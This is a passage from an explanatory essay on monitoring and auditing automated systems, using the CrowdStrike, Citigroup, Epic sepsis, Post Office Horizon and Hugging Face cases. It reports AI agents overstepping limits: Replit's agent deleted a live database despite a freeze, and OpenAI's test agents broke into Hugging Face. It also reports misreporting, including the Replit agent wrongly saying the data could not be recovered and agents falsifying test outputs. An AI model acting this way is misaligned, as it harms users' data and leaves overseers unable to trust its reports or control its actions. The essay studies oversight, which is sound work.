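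CrowdStrike, a security company whose Falcon software runs on customers' computers, already released some of its software in stages. According to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), new versions of the main program went first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the company also frequently sent out files of detection settings, which did not go through these stages.

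On 19 July 2024, at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike sent out an update that made Windows crash. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later. By then, the update had affected about 8.5 million devices, or roughly 109,000 a minute on average, according to a Microsoft estimate reported in TechTarget's article *CrowdStrike*. This was under 1% of all Windows devices, but they included computers at hospitals and airlines. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of the affected devices first and taken as long to withdraw it, about 85,000 would have been affected. A much smaller first group would probably have exposed the fault, since it crashed machines outright.

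CrowdStrike had tested the feature beforehand, but its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the new settings called for 21 inputs while the program supplied 20. The tests had used a wildcard in the last field, so the program never needed to read the missing input. The software that validated new files also checked them as if the program supplied 21. Several earlier files of the same type had worked on customers' machines since March. A ring limits the damage even when an error gets past checks like these because nobody anticipated it.

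Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it. It helped much less with those that had, because many of them crashed again before they could download the corrected version. Customers had to repair these machines by hand, and some first had to find an encryption recovery key. By 29 July, ten days after the crash, about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines running Falcon were online again. Automatic rollback would have had the same difficulty, so for this kind of fault, how many machines receive an update first matters more than how quickly it can be reversed.

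Sending security settings to everyone at once avoids delays that leave some customers exposed, which matters because attackers change their methods quickly. But the file of 19 July was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, and waiting an hour or two for the first ring would probably have done little harm. After the outage, CrowdStrike introduced rings for these files too, with a waiting period after each one, and gave customers more control over when the files arrive.

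The new software also has to be in real use during each stage. Knight installed its code on a few servers at a time over several days, but the retail programme did not start until 1 August, so the exposure to flagged orders came all at once.

### Agents whose steps are all permitted

An AI agent chooses its own sequence of steps, so it is hard to predict the total result from a list of permitted actions. Suppose a company lets a customer-service agent refund up to $50 without approval. If a misunderstanding leads it to issue 20 refunds a minute, each for $50, for ten hours overnight, it pays out $600,000 even though every refund complies with the rule. A cap on total refunds per hour would prevent this.

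Combinations of different actions are harder to limit. An agent may have good reason to read customer records, create files and send email. If it puts the records in a file and emails the file to a stranger, it has caused a data breach using only permitted actions. Capping the number of emails would not help much, since one is enough. The company would need a rule about the sequence, such as one that stops an agent from sending anything outside the company after it has read customer records.

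The deletion of a database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 shows how much harm an ordinary permission can allow. Replit sells an agent that writes and runs software for its users. Jason Lemkin, a technology investor who was using it to build an application, reported publicly that the agent had deleted his live database even though he had told it to make no further changes. An agent that builds applications needs permission to run commands that alter a database, but here the same permission also covered the live data. Lemkin's freeze was an instruction to the agent that no technical control enforced, so it was closer to Citigroup's soft warnings than to a hard block.

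Lemkin recovered the data, although the agent had told him this was impossible. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. With that separation, the same mistake would affect a development copy that no customer depends on.

An hourly cap would have been little use to Lemkin, because one command can destroy a whole database. When a single action can do all the harm, the time budget is close to zero, so the limit has to apply to that action. It might block the agent's access to live data, delay every deletion by a day, or require approval. A backup that the agent cannot alter also limits the harm, because it makes the deletion reversible.

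### Whether the limits make monitoring unnecessary

These cases suggest the objection that, if preventive limits provide the protection, a company could spend its money on better limits and do without monitoring staff. Citigroup's automatic controls stopped about 94% of the mistaken basket by value, while its monitoring staff stopped none of it.

The objection is largely right for very fast faults. Nobody can react in time to an algorithm that sends $6 million of orders a second, so monitoring can at best protect against the next fault.

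But the rest of the Citigroup case counts against it. At 9:07, about ten minutes after the orders began to trade, the trader opened a separate risk screen to check that a colleague had booked the client's trade. The trader expected to see a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if shares rose, but saw one of $800 million in the opposite direction, growing quickly. The trader found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 9:10. By then, $24.6 billion of orders remained unsold, and no automatic control had suspended them. The limits had slowed the sales enough for someone who knew what the position should be to intervene.

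A limit low enough to catch every error would also block many legitimate orders, so someone still has to look for the errors below the limit. The New York block of $4 billion would have stopped the $444 billion basket, but it would have let through a mistaken basket of $3.9 billion, 67 times the size of the intended trade.

Monitoring can also prevent harm before any limit is reached. The first of Knight's 97 emails came almost an hour and a half before the market opened. The SEC found that a procedure for acting on such messages could have prevented the whole event, whereas Knight would still have lost tens of millions of dollars with the hypothetical block at $500 million.

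Companies also have to monitor the limits, because people change them. In March 2020, when markets were volatile, Citigroup raised the price move at which one of its controls suspended trading in a share from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed the setting until after the error of May 2022. The FCA found that the old level would have suspended more of the orders. The PRA also found that, in just over a year, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders had changed a maximum-size setting in another system 985 times without the approval the firm's policy required.

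A limit can even cause a loss. In May 2018, Citigroup was due to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares for a client at the closing price, so that the two trades would cancel out. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its maximum size. Staff saw that the purchase had failed, split it in two and resent the first part without a price limit. They didn't notice until after the close that the sale had failed too. The purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The exchange's limit had worked as designed, but someone needed to see both rejections and understand that the orders were linked.

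## Measurability: whether harm shows in the data, and how soon

The exchange recorded its rejection of Citigroup's sale at once, so staff only had to look for it. Many harms leave no such record. If a lender refuses a loan to someone who would have repaid it, or a hospital's software overlooks an infection, the dashboard may look the same as it would if no error had occurred.

A harm is measurable to the extent that the signal tracks the harm itself rather than a convenient substitute, the truth about each case becomes known, and it becomes known within the time budget. The bank's doubled invoices could meet all three conditions, since staff can compare payments with invoices and determine within minutes whether each payment was due. Bad loans are harder to measure. Default is close to the harm the lender cares about, but it takes months or years to appear, and it never appears for applicants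 the lender refused. Errors in public benefits can stay hidden even longer.

Slow outcomes can make a system look better than it is. Suppose 5% of a lender's 10,000 older loans have defaulted, and the lender then issues 10,000 new ones under looser rules. The new loans have had no time to fail, so the overall default rate drops to 2.5% even though the new loans are riskier. Comparing loans at the same age avoids this, but the lender still has to wait. Supervisors often have to choose between waiting for a valid signal and using an earlier, less reliable one. The lender could watch for missed first instalments, which show up within weeks, but some borrowers who miss one have only forgotten, and many who later default pay the first few on time.

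### The Epic sepsis model

Medical data often relies on substitute measures because the harm itself is hard to record. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, gives the example of using the cost of a patient's care to estimate how much care they need. Someone who can't get to a doctor costs little, however ill they are. Software that predicts cost could rank that person as healthy and still score well for accuracy.

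The best-known failure of a hospital alert system also came from using a substitute measure. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to many US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had developed the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and had dated the start of each case from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at about the time they recognised it, when an alert adds little.

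Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked this first version against clinical criteria in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They reviewed 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan's university hospital in 2018 and 2019, and ignored scores that came after a clinician had acted. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays. The model missed 1,709 of these, so its sensitivity was 33%, although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. About 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Only 183 of the septic patients it identified had not received antibiotics in time, the patients for whom an alert could have made the most difference.

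The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5. The results differed largely because the two analyses defined sepsis and its onset differently, and one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong.

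These results no longer describe hospitals that have moved to the second version, which Epic released in 2022 and trained on a clinical definition called Sepsis-3. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used it, though more than 100 health care organisations still ran the first version. Both figures come from Epic and appear in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), the largest evaluation so far, which covered 227,091 hospital visits. Two other studies ran the model without showing clinicians its scores: *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) and a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026).

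| Evaluation of version 2 | AUC per hospital visit | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Median warning before onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues (2026), four US health systems | 0.82 to 0.92 | 60%, which the researchers fixed in advance | 13% to 26% | 1.9 to 10.3 hours |
| Dutta and colleagues, nine hospitals | 0.89 | 82% | 11% | 3.4 hours |
| Tuttle and colleagues, three hospitals | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% | 2 hours |

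The second version beat the first at all four health systems where researchers compared them. How much better it is depends on how one defines sepsis and which scores one includes. Dutta and colleagues tested the same scores for the same patients against three standard definitions of sepsis. The number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94. When they kept only the scores from before a clinician first ordered a lactic acid test, a common step when staff suspect sepsis, the AUC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

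The usual analysis takes one score per patient, the highest in the hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. Clinicians can't choose scores this way during a stay because they don't yet know how it will end. When Tuttle and colleagues instead judged the scores hour by hour, the AUC dropped from 0.86 to 0.62.

The 60% figure also leaves out some patients with sepsis. The model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis during that time. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the share flagged there from 60% to about 42%. Sepsis-3 also requires that a clinician ordered cultures and antibiotics, so it excludes patients whose sepsis nobody treated.

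In the study by Tuttle and colleagues, half of the patients the model correctly flagged met the criteria for sepsis within two hours of the alert, and a quarter did so within 45 minutes. This may leave enough time to start antibiotics if someone responds at once. None of these three evaluations measured whether alerts saved lives.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

A lender learns whether the applicants it accepts repay, but not whether those it refused would have. Suppose it accepts 600 of 1,000 applicants and 30 of them default. Its dashboard shows a default rate of 5%, whether 100 or 300 of the 400 refused applicants would have repaid.

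Researchers call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, says it arises because the data for judging a new system come from the decision process the system is supposed to improve. It affects bail, where judges see new offences only by defendants they release, and medicine, where doctors confirm a disease only in patients they test. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) also lists hiring, child welfare, financial audits and content moderation.

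Testing a credit model on accepted applicants tends to overstate its performance. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) explain that an earlier model already rated these applicants the least risky, so the test leaves out many of the hard cases. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that such tests misrepresent a model's fairness as well as its accuracy.

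One response is to estimate how refused applicants would have behaved from accepted applicants who resemble them. This fails when staff refused people for reasons missing from the data. For example, a model might recommend approving an applicant whom a loan officer then rejects because of a court judgment for debt that the model has no record of. Kozodoi and colleagues found that filling in the missing outcomes improved credit models only modestly. Correcting how the models were evaluated helped more, and their results suggest this could raise profit by about 8% when lenders use the corrected evaluation to decide how many applicants to accept.

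The more direct remedy is to accept a few of the refused applicants at random and see whether they repay. Kozodoi and colleagues had access to a rare set of loans that a lender had approved this way. If our lender accepted 400 of them this way over a year and a quarter defaulted, it would know the default rate among refused applicants to within about four percentage points. At $2,000 per default, it would lose $200,000 before counting the profit on the 300 good loans. Many lenders could afford that, but a court can't release dangerous defendants at random to collect better data. Researchers have instead compared judges who handle similar defendants, since a lenient judge releases some people whom a strict one would detain.

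Supervisors can sometimes see what would have happened without a refusal. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) concerns software that declines certain trades on a cryptocurrency exchange. Market prices are public, so a supervisor can see roughly how a declined trade would have turned out. A bank that blocks a legitimate payment also usually learns of the mistake, because the customer complains. A refused borrower, however, has no comparable way to prove that they would have repaid.

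### Decisions that shape the data

A system's decisions can hide outcomes, and they can also change the records that supervisors use to check it. The standard example is predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will occur and police patrol accordingly. Suppose a northern and a southern district have equal amounts of crime, but past records put 60% of it in the north because police patrolled there more. The software divides 100 patrols in proportion, 60 to the north and 40 to the south. If each patrol records five offences a week, the new records show 300 offences in the north and 200 in the south. The 60% forecast therefore appears correct every week, although the true split is even. If the software instead sent every patrol to the district with more recorded crime, the new records would show no offences in the south.

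More data of the same kind won't reveal the error, and retraining can make it worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple mathematical example in which a model receives outcomes only for the cases it accepts, and all of those cases turn out well. Each round of retraining on these outcomes pushes the model toward its most confident setting. A supervisor checking the policing software needs evidence that doesn't depend on where the patrols go, such as a survey asking residents whether they have been victims of crime. Emergency calls may help too, but residents who distrust the police may call less often.

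This problem also affects the sepsis evaluations, though less severely. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which then help classify the patient as septic and make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. They found no rise in recorded sepsis after the hospitals switched versions, which is somewhat reassuring, but those hospitals had already been using the first version's alerts. Running a model silently, as the other two evaluations did, removes its influence on the records, but patients go without its alerts during the evaluation.

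### Discrimination across many cases

A single refused loan rarely shows discrimination, since almost any refusal has a plausible reason. A pattern may appear only when someone compares groups, which is why Gaube and colleagues assign group fairness to people who review aggregate data over days or weeks. If a lender approves 60% of one group and 55% of another, it needs about 1,500 applicants from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A branch with ten applicants a day, split evenly between the groups, would take 300 working days to see that many. The lender must also record or estimate each applicant's group.

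A lender can easily measure approval rates, because it knows its decision on every applicant. Whether a difference in approval rates between groups is unfair depends on how many people in each group would have repaid. To compare how the system treats equally creditworthy people, the lender needs to know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls it naive to measure disparities in that treatment among accepted applicants alone.

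Recorded outcomes can be biased. If doctors diagnose a disease less often in women than in men who are equally ill, a model that repeats the pattern will appear equally accurate for both. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* describes such biases as fundamentally unobservable in purely observational data, because the records can't show whether a difference between groups is real. Finding out may take a dedicated experiment.

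### How many clean cases rule out a rare harm

Suppose a supervisor can determine whether any case involved harm by checking it. If harm occurs at a rate p, the chance of finding none in n randomly chosen cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the rate after n clean cases. After 300 clean cases, the upper bound is still 1%. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence level, the supervisor needs about 30,000 clean cases, which would take 300 days at 100 checks a day.

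A system that makes a million decisions a day could pass this test and still do harm 100 times a day. One harmful case among the 30,000 would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 10,000, and the supervisor would need about 47,000 cases in total, with no further harm, to bring it back down to 1 in 10,000.

The rule also assumes that the checker recognises every harmful case. If the checker misses a fifth of them, 30,000 apparently clean cases rule out only rates above 1.25 in 10,000. The small samples often used to validate data prove much less. Dutta and colleagues confirmed their sepsis definitions by reviewing 35 random patient records. Even if all 35 were correct, the error rate could be as high as about 8%, which is more than the share of visits that involved sepsis under the broadest definition (2.9%).

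A bank that checks only the payments its rules have flagged learns nothing about the rate of harm among the rest, so it must also check a random sample of those. Suppose it has 100,000 payments, of which 1,000 are flagged, and enough staff to check 1,000. It could check 500 flagged payments and 500 chosen at random from the 99,000 unflagged ones. If the random ones are all harmless, the bank can be about 95% confident that at most 0.6% of the unflagged payments, or nearly 600, are harmful. No sample can reveal a fault that has not yet had a chance to occur, such as one that appears only at the end of the tax year.

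### Detecting a change

A system that was safe last month may be less safe now. Supervisors who compare each week's error rate with the previous week's can easily miss a modest change, because small weekly samples vary so much by chance. Sequential methods instead accumulate evidence from one case to the next. One widely used method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for inspecting factory output.

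Suppose 1% of a system's decisions are normally wrong, and the supervisor wants to know if this rises to 2%. The method works as follows:

1. Start a score at zero.
2. Add 0.693 for each checked case that is wrong, and subtract 0.0102 for each one that is right.
3. If the score falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the score reaches 11.5.

Each amount in step 2 is the logarithm of how many times as likely that result is at the higher error rate (2%) as at the normal rate (1%). A wrong decision is twice as likely, so its amount is ln(0.02/0.01) = 0.693. A right decision is slightly less likely, so its amount is ln(0.98/0.99) = −0.0102. It takes about 68 right decisions to cancel a wrong one. At the normal rate there are 99 right decisions for every wrong one, so the score keeps returning to zero, but at 2% there are only 49, so it climbs. The reset in step 3 prevents a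 long run of good performance from pushing the score so far below zero that it would hide a later decline.

The alarm level depends on how many false alarms the supervisor will accept. Setting it at ln(100,000), or 11.5, ensures an average of at least 100,000 checked cases between false alarms. Once the error rate has doubled, the score rises by an average of 0.0039 per case, so the alarm comes after roughly 11.5 ÷ 0.0039, or about 2,900 checked cases. That takes 29 days at 100 checks a day and 3 days at 1,000. If the system makes 100,000 decisions a day, the doubled error rate causes about 29,000 extra wrong decisions before the alarm at 100 checks a day, and about 2,900 at 1,000.

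This estimate is cautious, because an alarm level of 11.5 produces far fewer false alarms than one per 100,000 cases. A more exact calculation allows a lower alarm level and cuts the delay to roughly 1,200 cases, or 12 days at 100 checks a day. Larger changes are much quicker to detect. By the first approximation, a chart designed for a jump from 1% to 5% would raise the alarm after about 280 cases.

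The method requires the correct answer for each checked case. If that answer takes a month to arrive, detection takes a month longer. The method also requires an accurate baseline. If the system's normal error rate were actually 1.5%, higher than assumed, the score would gradually rise and eventually trigger an alarm even though nothing had changed.

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that all monitoring of medical AI should come with explicit guarantees about error rates and use as few confirmed outcomes as possible. But a review they cite found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release.

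### What practitioners say they cannot yet measure

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked people who build, use and study AI systems where monitoring falls short. Its report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), draws on three online workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. The workshops had 33 participants from federal agencies, 26 invited outside experts and 157 people from NIST's AI Consortium. These add up to 216, although the report gives a total of over 250. Staff took near-verbatim notes instead of recording the sessions, and two reviewers sorted the statements by theme.

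Many of the complaints are about the difficulty of establishing the truth in individual cases. Participants lacked high-quality reference data to compare a system's outputs with, and some asked how to tell when a model has become stale. They also wanted baselines and thresholds that would trigger a review, both of which a method like CUSUM requires. Some effects are visible only through long-term tracking. One participant said that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy, so user feedback is another outcome that is recorded selectively.

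Other gaps concern how to interpret the data. Participants cited Goodhart's law, by which a measure tends to lose its value once people use it as a target, and the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are plentiful. They said that they could learn little from usage logs about what users intend or how users change their behavior over time. Practitioners also could not reliably detect a system that behaves differently when it is being observed. Broad social effects are even harder to detect, because a harm spread over thousands of people may not be visible in any one of them.

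Rao and colleagues document what experts reported and do not test whether a given harm is unmeasurable. Some participants were invited and others were members of a consortium, so how often a topic came up is weak evidence of its importance. The workshops also predate the AI systems of 2026. Still, lenders and hospitals have had the same problems with missing reference data and delayed outcomes for decades, using much simpler models, so newer systems probably have them too.

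### Expert review of sampled cases

People can supervise a system without an automatic signal of harm if they can check its outputs themselves. For example, no automatic measure shows whether a hospital's software writes accurate discharge summaries, but a doctor can compare a summary with the patient's notes. If doctors review 300 random summaries and find serious errors in 12, the error rate is about 4%, and plausibly between 2% and 7%. The hospital can then decide whether to keep using the software. In sepsis research, manual review by physicians remains the standard against which researchers judge automated definitions.

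Good reviews need some structure. In *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System*, pharmacists trained together on sample cases before evaluating alerts about prescriptions. Two pharmacists judged each alert independently and resolved disagreements by discussion. They assessed separately whether the alert had followed its rule correctly, whether it was clinically relevant and whether it was useful, because an alert can follow its rule correctly and still be of no use.

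Expert review is slow and expensive when harm is rare. Ruling out a harm rate above 1 in 10,000 requires reviewing 30,000 cases, which would take 5,000 hours at ten minutes each, or about three years of one person's work. Reviewers could focus on cases that look risky, but only for risks they have thought of.

Experts can't determine an outcome that never happened. A loan officer who rereads a refused application can tell whether the refusal followed policy, but not whether the applicant would have repaid. Agreement between two reviewers doesn't settle this, since they may share the same training and prejudices. Discrimination is hard to detect by reviewing applications one at a time, but reviewers can test for it by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in one trait, such as the applicant's sex.

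Most reviews of samples also come too late to protect the people whose cases are sampled, and cases outside the sample get no review. Suppose a hospital issues 10,000 patient summaries in February, and in March it reviews a sample and finds serious errors in 12 of them, or 4%. It can correct those 12 and change the software, but nearly 400 other patients still have a summary with a serious error. If one such error could be fatal, the hospital needs a doctor to approve each summary before it goes out, however good its sampling is.

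## Auditability: whether a record allows the past to be reconstructed

A doctor can check a software-written discharge summary against the patient's notes because the notes still exist and people wrote them. Without the notes, the doctor could judge only whether the summary sounded plausible. Every later review needs this kind of evidence, but a system can store a lot of data without providing it.

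Logging means storing events as they happen. Traceability means being able to link an outcome to its causes. Auditability also requires that an independent person can reach a finding and defend it against someone who disputes it. When the faulty update made the bank pay every invoice twice, a log would have contained two payments of, say, $8,000 to the same supplier. The error is traceable if the bank can connect the second payment to an invoice it had already paid and to the software version it installed at 9:00. If the software's vendor then blames a clerk for entering the invoice twice, an outside accountant needs enough evidence to rule that out.

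### What a usable record contains

| Contents | For the doubled invoices | What an auditor can't settle without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The invoices as the software received them | Whether the supplier billed twice |
| System version | The software and settings in use at each payment | Whether the update changed anything |
| Permissions | What the software and each employee had authority to do | Whether anyone exceeded their authority |
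| Actions | Each payment instruction, and who or what sent it | Whether the software or a person sent the second payment |
| Effects | The money that reached the supplier | How much the bank lost |
| Human interventions | Every manual change, approval and halt | Whether staff caused the fault or made it worse |
| Trustworthy times | Times from a clock that staff and software can't reset | Whether the update came before the first double payment |

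Companies often record a system's actions but not their effects, so the record may not show whether an instruction failed or ran twice. Accurate times also matter, because a cause has to come before its effect. If the clocks on two servers differ by two minutes, a double payment made at 9:01 can be logged at 8:59, before the 9:00 update that caused it.

With older software, an auditor can sometimes fill a gap in the record by running the same version on the same input again. This is less reliable for AI models because, as Rao and colleagues point out, they may behave differently given the same input. The record therefore has to include the original output.

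### Who makes the record

A record that the supervised system makes of itself is weaker evidence than one made separately, because a single fault can corrupt both the system and its record. If payment software mistakes each double payment to a supplier for a single one, its log will look correct. The company that runs the software may also be able to alter the log, and may have a reason to. The supplier's bank produces its statement with separate software and gains nothing by hiding the error. If the statement and the log disagree, the auditor knows that at least one is wrong, which the auditor could not learn from the log alone.

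A company can make later alterations detectable by chaining the entries in a log. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and changing one character of the text produces a completely different code. The software calculates each entry's code from the entry itself and the code before it:

code(n) = hash(entry n, code(n − 1))

In a chained log, each entry has a code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code, so changing entry 500 changes its code and every later one. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all of these codes to hide the change, so the company has to deposit the latest code with an outsider at regular intervals. An auditor can then tell whether anyone has changed an entry since the deposit, but not whether the entry was true when the software wrote it.

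### The Post Office and Horizon

Subpostmasters run branches of the British Post Office, mostly as independent contractors. From 1999 they had to use Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, which calculated how much cash a branch should hold. If a branch held less, the Post Office generally made whoever ran it pay the difference, and prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft or false accounting. About 1,000 people were prosecuted and convicted in the period the public inquiry examined, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*, which summarises the inquiry's first volume. For years the Post Office answered complaints by calling Horizon "robust", as Henderson Chambers' *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020) recounts.

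A group of 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office. In the High Court's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu staff could insert, edit or delete data in branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied. In the older version of Horizon, some of these insertions could look like the subpostmaster's own transactions, so subpostmasters who denied making an entry were contradicting the only record of who had made it.

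The accused subpostmasters also couldn't obtain the records that might have supported them. A branch could print reports of its recent transactions, but Fujitsu held the fuller audit data and the log of known errors. The Post Office could request the audit data, yet in many of the prosecutions that the Court of Appeal reviewed in 2021, there was no sign that it had done so. During the group's lawsuit, the Post Office at first resisted disclosing the error log. Horizon logged plenty of data, and Fujitsu's engineers could trace some faults to their causes, but the accused had no means of auditing the system.

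English law made this worse. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, and courts then presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't. The change sensibly saved court time on records that few people dispute, such as till receipts. But a defendant has little chance of rebutting the presumption when the evidence of a fault is in the files of the prosecutor and its supplier.

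The presumption also relies on the software's general reliability, which doesn't settle whether it was right in the disputed case. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts every week, and the software produces a false shortfall once in every 10,000 balances. It is right 99.99% of the time, yet it produces 52 false shortfalls a year. If theft causes 52 real ones, half of the shortfalls that reach investigators are false. A fairer rule would let a company rely on its computer records only after it had disclosed the known errors and every remote change.

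Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the inquiry, published the first volume of his report in July 2025. It mainly covers the harm to subpostmasters and their compensation. According to The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame*, it also concludes that Post Office bosses should have known Horizon was faulty and "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Five further volumes will give a fuller account of who knew what. *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (July 2026) put their completion "some months away", partly because of the huge quantity of documents.

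The police have the same difficulty. They hold eight million documents and want to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*. They say they need 210 investigators to meet that date and currently have 111.

### The Hugging Face intrusion as a problem of reconstruction

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators began work within days and had detailed records and help from both companies, but they still could not establish everything that had happened.

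OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. By then the company had more than 17,000 recorded events, from which it could work out a timeline and identify the credentials the attacker had touched, but it did not know which AI model was behind the attack or whose it was.

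On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity inside the company that had no apparent link to Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack. During its own investigation, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. A week after the attack ended, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July. The match between the two companies' records was convincing because they had collected them separately.

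*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of how Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions taken between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face compared the agents' logs from an outside computer they had used with its own platform's logs.

OpenAI also invited outside investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one).

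They established that about 700 agents took part in the attack and that roughly 95% of them ran on an unreleased research model. The agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. In their reasoning, they often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task.

To find out how complete the transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. With a sample of 100, that estimate is uncertain by about six percentage points either way, but few investigations estimate how much of the record they are missing.

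Other gaps were harder to measure. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated the action times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

Agents falsified results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found only small, obvious tests but could not rule out subtler falsifications. They also could not rule out that agents had altered messages on the message board, which OpenAI copied on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the computers that held it. The investigators thought significant alteration unlikely, partly because the attempts they saw had failed.

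The three investigators also had far too much to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators were not confident they would have noticed if it had misled them.

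The inquiry's independence had limits too. OpenAI set the dates it covered, selected the transcripts by searching for relevant terms, and could remove confidential material from the published report. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems. Still, they took no fee, and when they said that the first 285 or so transcripts were incomplete, OpenAI supplied a much larger set. They also said there were no important redactions beyond those they described. Their findings about what the agents did are therefore fairly strong. But the inquiry did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation were adequate, so the public must rely mainly on OpenAI's account of both. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

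### What Article 12 requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Once the duties for these systems begin to apply, each must be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after release, and helping the organisation that uses the system monitor its operation.

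For remote biometric identification, such as software that searches for faces in a crowd, the article requires the logs to include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Other articles require providers and users to retain the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

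For most high-risk systems, Article 12 therefore states what the logs are for but not what they must contain. It does not require that anyone outside the company hold a copy or that tampering be detectable. Authorities can request the logs. Some people can demand an explanation of a decision that affects them, but Article 12 gives them no right to the underlying logs. Technical standards may fill some of these gaps.

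Six months is also short, since a loan can take longer than that to default and many subpostmasters needed records from more than ten years earlier. A company that deletes its logs after the minimum period may comply with the Act but still be unable to answer a complaint.

### Storage, privacy and split records

*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) uses the example of a bank whose agents check new clients' identity and credit history. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that recording every model call, reasoning step and tool use would make the cost of keeping and processing the data impractical.

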